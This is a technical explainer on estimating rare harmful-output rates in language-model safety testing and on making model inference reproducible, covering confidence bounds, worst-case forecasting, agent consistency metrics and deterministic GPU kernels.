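The usual formula for a standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero when a test finds no harmful outputs, as if the auditor could be certain that the model never causes harm. A better approach is to find the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean test. If p is the chance of harm per run and n the number of independent runs, then

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n

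The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Medical researchers call this bound the rule of three and use it for side effects that they did not observe in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, adds that reviewers should ask how thoroughly the trial's investigators looked for side effects. A judge model can also miss harmful answers. If it catches only 80% of them, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n.

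| Runs without a harmful output | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

The same calculation shows how many runs are needed to find a rare behaviour. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 behaviour at least once, an auditor needs about 2,995 runs. For a one-in-a-million behaviour, the auditor needs about three million.

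If a test finds one harmful output in n runs, the upper bound on the rate is about 4.7/n, and if it finds two, the bound is about 6.3/n. Even ten harmful outputs in 10,000 runs leave a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. Confirming an improvement takes more runs still, about 47,000 of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000.

Two careful auditors can also reach opposite conclusions about rare harm. If the true rate is one in 1,000 and each does 1,000 runs, there is a 46% chance that only one of them finds any harmful outputs. Their results are still compatible. For example, zero and two harmful outputs give upper bounds of 0.3% and 0.6%, both above the true rate.

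### Many prompts or many repeats

The rule of three requires independent runs drawn from the situation the claim is about. Three thousand identical greedy reruns of one prompt count as a single run, while the same number of sampled answers to that prompt does support a bound, but only for that prompt.

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 always leads to harm and the others never do. The average rate is 0.1%, but the chance of finding any harm depends on how the auditor spends 3,000 runs:

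| Design | Chance of seeing harm |
|---|---|
| 3,000 prompts, one answer each | 95% |
| 300 prompts, ten answers each | 26% |
| One prompt, 3,000 answers | 0.1% |

If every prompt instead had the same 0.1% chance of harm, all three designs would find it 95% of the time. Real models fall somewhere in between. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a test with three answers per prompt, in which 14.4% of answers failed on average. No answers failed for 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, while several prompts failed all three times.

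Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, with no attempt at a jailbreak. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was less than one in a million with the original wording, but 19% with the rewording most likely to produce one. Repeating the original question thousands of times would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers.

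The best way to estimate an average failure rate is to collect one answer to each of many different prompts, at the settings users will get. Repeated answers to the same prompt are useful for finding which prompts are dangerous. The prompts also have to resemble the use being evaluated, because a list of harmful requests gives the failure rate for harmful requests, which is usually much higher than the rate across all traffic.

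### Estimating very low rates without waiting for them

An auditor who has the model's weights can use importance sampling to estimate the probability of harm on a given prompt with far fewer samples. Importance sampling draws answers from an altered version of the model that produces harmful ones more often, then corrects for the alteration by adjusting how much each harmful answer counts. For example, an answer 1,000 times as likely under the altered version counts as one thousandth of a harmful answer.

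Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples with this approach and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion on two small models, for events whose true probability they could calculate separately. The main risk is that the estimate can be far too low if the altered version rarely produces some of the original's possible failures.

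Importance sampling does not solve the problem of prompts that nobody tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, try to forecast the worst prompt in a large deployment from a much smaller test:

1. For each test prompt, measure p, the probability that the model shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p).
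3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

On a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the probability by the same proportion. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by a third again gives 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts. The next step gives 1.7% for the worst prompt in a deployment of 100,000, which is over 150 times the highest probability in the test.

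Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts was to elicit the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have been much further off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

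Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers, the method was right 75% of the time when predicting whether any prompt would have more than a 50% chance of getting a useful instruction.

The forecast depends on the test prompts coming from the same distribution as the deployment prompts, and on the line staying straight far beyond the data. It also uses only ten scores, so a few unusual prompts can shift it. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users' behaviour changes, although attackers are likely to adapt.

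Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, checked the method on real user messages marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested.

A forecast can fail when the test contains no example of a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. In an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. At that rate, a test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts does not predict the attacks' effect. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that the method tends to overestimate risk when its assumptions hold, so its errors are usually cautious only when the test prompts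 are representative.

Angell and colleagues forecast the worst case from their own estimates more successfully, but under easier conditions. They randomly divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into a test set and a deployment set just over twice as large, so nearly every request must have had rewordings in both. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives another reason for caution. An apparent difference in how quickly extreme toxicity scores became rarer shrank about 30-fold when the sample grew from 2,000 prompts to 30,000.

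A high forecast is a good reason to test more before a release, but a low one is weak evidence of safety unless the developer can show that the test includes the kinds of prompts that cause the worst failures.

### Consistency across an agent's runs

An average rate also leaves out whether a model behaves the same way each time, which matters to anyone who has to rely on it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this separately from accuracy. They ran agents based on 15 models five times on each task, and calculated

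consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs have the same result, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks scores 1, while one that solves every task in three runs out of five has the same accuracy but scores 0.04. (Five runs flatter an unpredictable agent somewhat, since one that succeeded by coin flip would score 0.2 on average.)

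Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency across all the models, even though they set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability, which also covered robustness and how well agents predicted their own success, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases.

An agent that leaks customer data on every run would score 1 for consistency, so a high consistency score doesn't show that an agent is safe. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1%. In their comments on the NIST draft, the Princeton researchers ask evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the range of severity as well as averages.

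### One success in k runs, or k out of k

Two common ways of summarising repeated runs can make the same agent look excellent or poor. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent run, then

- pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k runs, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ;
- pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, is pᵏ.

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time almost certainly succeeds at least once in ten runs, but has only a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten.

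Showing that a model is safe to deploy requires the second measure, with a safe response counted as a success. If 99.9% of responses are safe, the chance that 1,000 responses are all safe is only 37%. The first measure suits tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can write a working cyberattack, because an attacker needs only one success.

An attacker can also keep repeating a request that the model usually refuses. For the 454 combinations of prompt and model with at least one fully compliant answer, Larsen estimated that an attacker would typically need two attempts. However, a high success rate over many attempts does not determine the rate per attempt. A prompt with a 5% chance of a harmful answer per attempt and one with a 50% chance would both almost certainly produce a harmful answer within 100 attempts.

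When prompts differ in risk, an auditor should calculate pass^k, the chance that k answers to the same prompt are all safe, for each prompt before averaging. Suppose half the prompts always get safe answers and the other half get them 98% of the time, for an average of 99%. Raising 0.99 to the power of 100 gives a pass^100 of 37%. Calculating pass^100 for each prompt first gives 100% for half the prompts and 13% for the other half, so the correct average is 57%.

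### Is greedy testing enough for a deterministic product?

If a product uses greedy decoding and deterministic software, users who send a prompt from the test will get exactly the answer that auditors saw. One run per prompt is then enough, and an attacker gains nothing by repeating a refused request.

But users will send prompts that the auditors did not test, and an attacker who can't get a different answer by repeating a request can reword it. The auditor still has to use a sample to estimate the rate of harm, which is now the share of prompts that lead to a harmful answer. If a greedy test on 300 representative prompts finds no harmful answers, the upper bound on that rate is still 1%, however reliably each answer repeats. If an untested prompt leads to a harmful answer, every user who sends it will get that same answer.

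The software can change too. In tests by Pape and colleagues, switching only the engine changed the jailbreak success rate by 8.9 points. In Larsen's greedy runs, which did not use batch-invariant kernels, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer all five times for only 17.6% of the prompts. Those kernels would not keep answers the same after an engine update or a move to new hardware, so the developer would need to repeat the safety test after each one.

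## Making reruns identical, and what it costs

To get identical output from a rerun, an evaluator has to recreate the original set-up and then stop the server's load from changing the order in which the GPU adds numbers. Recreating the set-up is mostly record-keeping. Controlling the order of addition adds a few per cent to the running time with some methods and more than doubles it with others.

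### The run record

The evaluator has to save the run record during the original run, because much of it disappears when the server shuts down.

| Item | What to save |
|---|---|
| Model | A hash of every weight file, and the number format (such as bfloat16) |
| Tokenizer | A hash of its files, including the chat template |
| Prompts | The exact bytes, and the token numbers that reached the model |
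| Software | Versions of the engine, attention library and GPU driver, with all settings |
| Hardware | GPU type and count, and how the engine divides the model among the GPUs |
| Batch policy | Maximum batch size, the order of requests, and the size of the pieces in which the engine reads long prompts |
| Cache | Whether prefix caching was on, and what the cache held at the start |
| Random state | Temperature, other sampling settings, and the seed of every request |
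| Scorer | The scoring code, and any judge model with a run record of its own |

The evaluator should keep the files as well as the hashes. The token numbers can reveal errors that aren't visible in the prompt text, such as the extra start marker that Ollama and LMDeploy added in Pape and colleagues' tests. A container image (one file that holds a complete software installation) is safer than a list of versions, but it doesn't include the GPU driver, which is installed on the host machine.

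Published papers often omit basic details about the software used. Verma cites a survey that found 9,018 papers whose authors ran language models on their own machines. Of those that released no code, only about 36% named the inference engine. A third of the code releases listed no software dependencies.

### Repeating the same batches

An evaluator who runs a fixed list of prompts on a private machine may not need special kernels. If the engine forms the same batches every time, ordinary kernels will usually add numbers in the same order. For such offline runs, vLLM has a setting that makes scheduling deterministic (VLLM_ENABLE_V1_MULTIPROCESSING=0). This approach depends on rerunning the whole list unchanged. Adding a prompt, changing the order or rerunning one failed question by itself produces different batches, and possibly different text.

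Some kernels also give varying results when the batch stays the same. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran one prompt by itself several times on an H100 GPU and got more than one answer. The cause was the default attention kernel in cuDNN, an NVIDIA library. At token 280, one score came out as 24.5 instead of 24.625, which reversed the order of the top two tokens. When they disabled that kernel, every repeat matched to the last bit. An evaluator should therefore run a single prompt alone a few times before looking for subtler causes.

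Restarting the server resets the prefix cache, but the cache fills again during the run, so a question can still get a different answer if the order of questions changes. Switching the cache off removes this dependence on order, but the server then has to reprocess the text that prompts share, so the extra work grows with the overlap. *Detent* (Xin, Feng et al., 2026) replayed chat conversations in which about 64% of prompt tokens repeated the previous turn. Without a cache, the server would have to process about 2.8 times as many prompt tokens.

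### Batch-invariant kernels

If the load varies, the evaluator needs kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines wrote the first widely used set, and both vLLM and SGLang built on it. It replaces the three kinds of operation that contain long sums:

- Normalization rescales the numbers that represent each token by a factor computed from all of them. The batch-invariant kernel leaves each token's whole sum to one core, even if other cores sit idle.
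- For matrix multiplication, the kernel divides the work in one fixed way, instead of switching to whichever division is fastest for the current batch.
- For attention, the kernel takes the earlier tokens in blocks of a fixed size, so the way it splits the sum depends on the length of the text and not on how many cores are free.

The rest of the engine has to keep those blocks whole. Engines process long prompts in pieces. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an example with two prompts of 6,000 tokens, a limit of 8,192 tokens per piece and blocks of 2,048 tokens. The first piece fits one whole prompt and 2,192 tokens of the other, so it would cut the second block of the other prompt after 144 tokens. If the first prompt were 100 tokens longer, the cut would come after 44 tokens. SGLang's developers changed the engine to end the piece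 at a block boundary and leave the rest for later.

Both engines now offer this as an option. In vLLM, the user sets VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as beta and lists the tested models. In SGLang, the user starts the server with --enable-deterministic-inference. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, prefix caching works in this mode with the FlashAttention 3 and Triton attention libraries, but not with FlashInfer.

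In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably these modes produce identical results. They ran the same texts while varying the batch, the size of the pieces and the contents of the cache, and compared the model's scores for every possible next token bit by bit. They also compared scores computed while the model was writing an answer with scores computed when the finished answer was read back in.

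On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons with either attention library, and SGLang's mode did the same with FlashAttention 3. With Triton, SGLang's mode passed every batch test but matched on only 3 of the 384 comparisons between writing and reading. The mismatch may not affect an ordinary rerun, but it can matter when a server runs short of memory, discards its stored computation for a half-written answer and later recomputes it by reading the text back in.

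Both modes failed some comparisons of every kind on Gemma3-4B. With FlashAttention 3, vLLM's mode matched on 193 of 296 batch comparisons and on none of the 90 that changed the size of the pieces. Some of Gemma 3's attention layers use only a window of recent tokens, and how FlashAttention 3 handles that window depends partly on the longest text in the batch. vLLM's list of tested models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3. These failures matter less to someone who only needs the tokens to match.

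Low-precision formats can also make a result depend on the other requests in the batch. Xin and colleagues point out that some 8-bit set-ups compute one scaling factor from all the requests in a batch, so another user's text can affect how the hardware rounds the evaluator's numbers. Using a fixed factor or a separate one for each token prevents this.

### What the engine modes cost

Published slowdown figures are easy to misread as losses in throughput. Thinking Machines' deterministic version of vLLM took 61.5% longer to complete a run, so it produced about 38% fewer tokens per second (1 − 1/1.615). Hatta overstates the loss by reporting the 61.5% as a drop in throughput. LMSYS's average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang is also extra running time, and corresponds to about 26% fewer tokens per second. It is the mean of six measurements on Qwen3-8B, which ranged from 24.4% to 46.0%.

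Newer measurements suggest that the slowdown from deterministic mode depends heavily on the model and the workload. Xin and colleagues' figures imply that, on a fixed list of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, SGLang produced 14 to 17% fewer tokens per second in deterministic mode than in its normal mode. With sampled answers of 1,024 tokens, throughput fell by about 20% on that model and 35% on two larger ones that each needed four GPUs. At these rates, an evaluation that normally takes ten hours would take roughly 12 to 15.

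vLLM's mode was slower in these studies. Qi and colleagues timed it on groups of four requests from eight benchmarks, and it took 118 to 150% longer than ordinary vLLM. The same ten-hour evaluation would take 22 to 25 hours.

On a busy live server the delays can be far worse. Xin and colleagues measured the typical time per output token at 1.6 to 6.3 times normal for SGLang's deterministic mode and 2.8 to 10.3 times for vLLM's. The largest ratios came from tests in which requests arrived faster than the deterministic engine could handle them, so the queue kept growing. Someone who submits a fixed list of questions and waits for all the answers can ignore those figures. Most of the newer measurements come from researchers presenting a faster alternative, so it is worth timing a few hundred prompts before a large run.

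The slower kernels did not make the models less accurate. Xin and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on the 1,319 GSM8K problems at three levels of load. With ordinary SGLang, the model's text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33, and accuracy was between 93.7% and 94.0%. In deterministic mode, the text never changed, and accuracy was 93.6%.

### Faster ways to get the same result

Xin and colleagues noticed that many of the fast kernels are already batch-invariant. Results still vary because the engine selects and configures kernels based on the batch. Their system, Detent, analyses this selection process and fixes the few values through which the batch can affect it, six for Llama-3.1-70B and nine for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Detent passed all 26 of their bit-level tests and took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token.

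Detent's speed depends on tuning those values for the expected traffic. In one test, values tuned for a different workload made it about four times slower. Changing the values can also change the output text, so they belong in the run record.

BlockLock fixes the shape of the batch without changing the kernels. Ordinary batching pads every prompt to the length of the longest one, so a request's position depends on the other requests in the batch. In BlockLock's main version, the engine pads each prompt to a fixed width, such as 192 positions for a prompt of 150 tokens, and keeps the number of requests constant. The other requests can then change in content and length without affecting the order of addition.

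Qi and colleagues tested five models on three types of GPU, batching each request with ten different sets of other requests. Pairs of runs gave identical text 52.59% of the time with ordinary padding and 100% of the time with BlockLock. BlockLock added 5.4 to 6.9% to the running time in vLLM. Its extra padding adds more time when prompts differ greatly in length, and a simpler PyTorch version added 43.5% on one workload.

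The guarantee no longer holds if the batch size changes. An evaluator running 1,319 questions in groups of four would have three left over and need to add a dummy request to fill the last group. BlockLock also doesn't yet support prefix caching, and its developers have not tested it on mixture-of-experts models.

*LLM-42* describes a method for servers on which only a few users need answers that repeat exactly. The engine generates text normally, rechecks those users' requests in batches of a fixed shape, and rolls back if a token differs. Other users keep most of the normal speed, whereas under batch-invariant kernels a single deterministic request cut the whole batch's throughput by 56% in the paper's test. LLM-42 is a poor choice for an evaluation in which every answer has to repeat, because the engine then has to check every request. In that case, Xin and colleagues measured its typical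 response time at four to five times Detent's.

*CoRun* (2026) describes another approach based on padding. It also reports that batch-invariant matrix multiplication was up to 36.2 times slower than the standard kernel, which is a reason to avoid special kernels where possible. That figure is the worst case for a single operation, and a whole model slows down far less.

### Agreement across GPU types and number formats

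None of the methods so far guarantees the same output on a different type of GPU. Engines use different kernels on different chips, and manufacturers don't fully specify the arithmetic of their fastest matrix units. Researchers have tried two remedies. One is to make the rounding errors so small that they rarely change a token, and the other is to prescribe every step of the arithmetic.

LayerCast, by Yuan and colleagues, makes the errors smaller by doing all the calculations in FP32. It stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each one to 32 bits just before using it. Across 12 configurations, fewer than 3.4% of MATH500 problems produced differing answers, compared with nearly all in bfloat16. LayerCast used 34% less memory than ordinary FP32.

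LayerCast saves memory but little time. Yuan and colleagues estimate that FP32 doubles the running time, but Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) timed FP32 with LayerCast in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* and found that each token took 4.2 to 13.1 times as long as in bfloat16. The higher figures are plausible because an H100's matrix units run 14.8 times as fast in bfloat16 as the chip runs in FP32.

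Zhu and colleagues also looked for the source of the errors. Most kernels already add in 32 bits internally, but they round their results to 16 bits before passing them to the next kernel. The researchers' method, HEAL, preserves more digits at those points by splitting a number into two 16-bit parts. For instance, 1.00012 rounds to 1 in either 16-bit format. HEAL would store the 1 and the remaining 0.00012 separately, multiply both by the weight on the fast 16-bit hardware, and add the results.

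The researchers tested five models on 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions, using two types of NVIDIA GPU and one from AMD. They compared each answer with the one from an H100 running in FP32. In bfloat16, 8 to 16.5% of answers differed from that reference. HEAL reduced this to 0.06 to 0.10%, or three to five questions, but each token took 70 to 120% longer than in bfloat16. A lighter version of HEAL left about 1% of answers different and, on Qwen3-14B, increased the time per token by 20 to 41%.

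HEAL therefore offers very good task-level reproducibility on different hardware, though the output is not identical. It may be enough for a regulator who wants two laboratories with different GPUs to reach the same verdicts, but it can't support a test that treats a single changed token as a failure.

The matrix multiplication kernels in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) use only standard 32-bit arithmetic and add numbers in an order that depends on the size of the matrices, not on the chip. Their results were identical to the last bit on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, and the kernels ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the best earlier method. Matrix multiplications make up most of the computation in a language model, but for a whole model's results to match exactly, attention and every other step need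 the same treatment.

Changing the number format can change a model's output even on one GPU. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found that 49 to 100% of prompts gave different text in bfloat16 and float16, although each format repeated its own output exactly. To partly fix this, they recomputed the last layer in FP32 whenever the top two scores were less than 0.001 apart. This added under 4% to the running time and raised exact agreement by 12 to 36 percentage points, but the benefit disappeared in batches of eight or more. Using the original format is simpler and works better, if the run record includes it.

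The table gives rough costs, since the researchers used different models and workloads.

| Method | What can change between runs | Measured agreement | Running time, normal = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang deterministic mode | Load, on the same installation | Complete on Llama-3.1-8B with FlashAttention 3, partial on Gemma3-4B | 1.2–1.5 |
| vLLM batch-invariant mode | Load, on the same hardware and version | Complete on Llama-3.1-8B, partial on Gemma3-4B | 2.2–2.5 |
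| Detent | Load, on the same installation with the same tuning | Complete in 26 tests | 1.04–1.17 per token |
| BlockLock | Neighbouring requests, but not the batch size | Complete on five models | 1.05–1.07 in vLLM |
| LayerCast | GPU type, GPU count and batch size | Text differs on under 3.4% of problems | 4.2–13.1 per token |
| HEAL | GPU type, including AMD | 0.06–0.10% of answers differ | 1.7–2.2 per token |

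### Seeds, commercial APIs and retired models

A seed controls the random draws but not the probabilities. Yuan and colleagues note that a change in the order of computation can also change which random numbers a request receives. SGLang's deterministic mode avoids this by computing the random numbers directly from the request's seed, so they don't depend on the request's place in the batch.

In that mode, SGLang uses the seed 42 for any request that doesn't specify one, so an evaluator who asks for ten sampled answers to a question will get the same answer ten times unless each request has its own seed. Xin and colleagues also found that the mode's seeded output changed in all 20 tests in which a neighbouring request used greedy decoding or a different sampling rule. The output stayed the same when every request sampled in the same way, so an evaluation should not share a server with requests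 that sample differently.

Customers of a commercial API can't choose the GPU, the engine version or the batch, and usually can't find out what they were, so half of the run record stays blank. Microsoft promises a "best effort" at reproducibility, which means it tries to reuse the random draws. Its service can also return a system fingerprint, a code for the server's configuration. If the fingerprint changes, an exact match is less likely. Even if it stays the same, the outputs may differ because the load on the server can vary.

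Once a provider withdraws a model, as happened to half of those in Sarkar's study, nobody outside the company can rerun it. A team that needs an exact test to last for years should build it on a model with public weights, keep its own copy of the weights and the container image, and make sure it will still have access to the same type of GPU.

### Recorded environments for agents

An agent's run can change even if the model is deterministic, because the agent also reads outside information that can differ between runs. A search engine returns new results, a test program prints how long it took, and many system prompts include today's date. Even a one-digit difference in any of these changes the model's input.

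The simplest control is to have the test software save every tool call and its reply during the original run. During a rerun, a stand-in for each tool compares the agent's new call with the saved one and, if they match, returns the saved reply. Replaying saved replies is fast and can't affect real systems. The software should also supply the original date and time. It should replay any time-outs from the recording, since a slower machine might otherwise cut off a command that finished the first time.

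A recording stops being valid as soon as the agent does something different. Suppose an agent originally ran a program's tests and three failed, but in the rerun it edits a file first. The recording still contains three failures, although the edit might have fixed them. If the stand-in returned that reply, the agent could be responding to failures that no longer exist. The stand-in should stop at the first call that doesn't match and report where the mismatch occurred.

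Small numerical differences can make an agent's run depart from its recording. When Qi and colleagues changed the batch shape, the model wrote a different function call for 2 of 188 requests. If each step of a run had that chance of changing, independently of the others, 41% of 50-step runs would depart from the recording (1 − (186/188)⁵⁰). Recorded tools are therefore most useful with deterministic inference.

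Environment snapshots are better suited to comparing two versions of an agent that may act differently. A snapshot is a copy of the files, databases and installed programs the agent can use, and the test software restores it before each run. If the agent takes a new action, the environment carries it out and returns a real reply. For the environment to be repeatable too, the team must control sources of variation such as random file names and the order in which parallel tests finish. Live websites can't go into a snapshot, but the team can include saved copies of the pages the agent is likely to need.

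### Checking that the set-up works

A deterministic mode can fail on a particular model or GPU without warning. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025) reports that none of the several small models tested was batch-invariant under the first version of vLLM's deterministic mode. The check below takes much less time than a full evaluation.

1. Choose a few dozen prompts of very different lengths, and let the model write long answers.
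2. Run each prompt alone on a freshly started server. At every position, save a hash of the token number and a hash of the model's scores, with all their digits.
3. Run the prompts again among other requests, in batches of several sizes and in a different order. Change the size of the pieces in which the engine reads long prompts. Repeat with the cache already full, under heavy load, and on every machine that the evaluation will use.
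4. Compare the hashes. Any difference in the scores is a failure if the job requires identical internal numbers. If it requires only identical text, a difference in the scores alone is a warning that some other prompt may diverge.
5. Switch the deterministic mode off and repeat the check, which should now fail.

The last step shows that the test conditions can make outputs differ. In LMSYS's tests of ordinary SGLang, one set of 50 trials produced 18 different outputs and another produced only one, so an evaluator who used only the second set would have learned nothing about the deterministic mode. SGLang includes several of these tests, and the expected result is a single output across all trials.

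Hashes show where two runs first differ but not by how much, so it helps to keep the full scores for a few prompts. The evaluator should repeat the check after every change to the engine, driver or model.

Testing can cover only the conditions that somebody thought of. Qin and colleagues built an engine called Vosti and proved by computer that batching, caching and scheduling can't change its scores. The proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU behave correctly. Vosti's results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it runs on only one GPU and is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.
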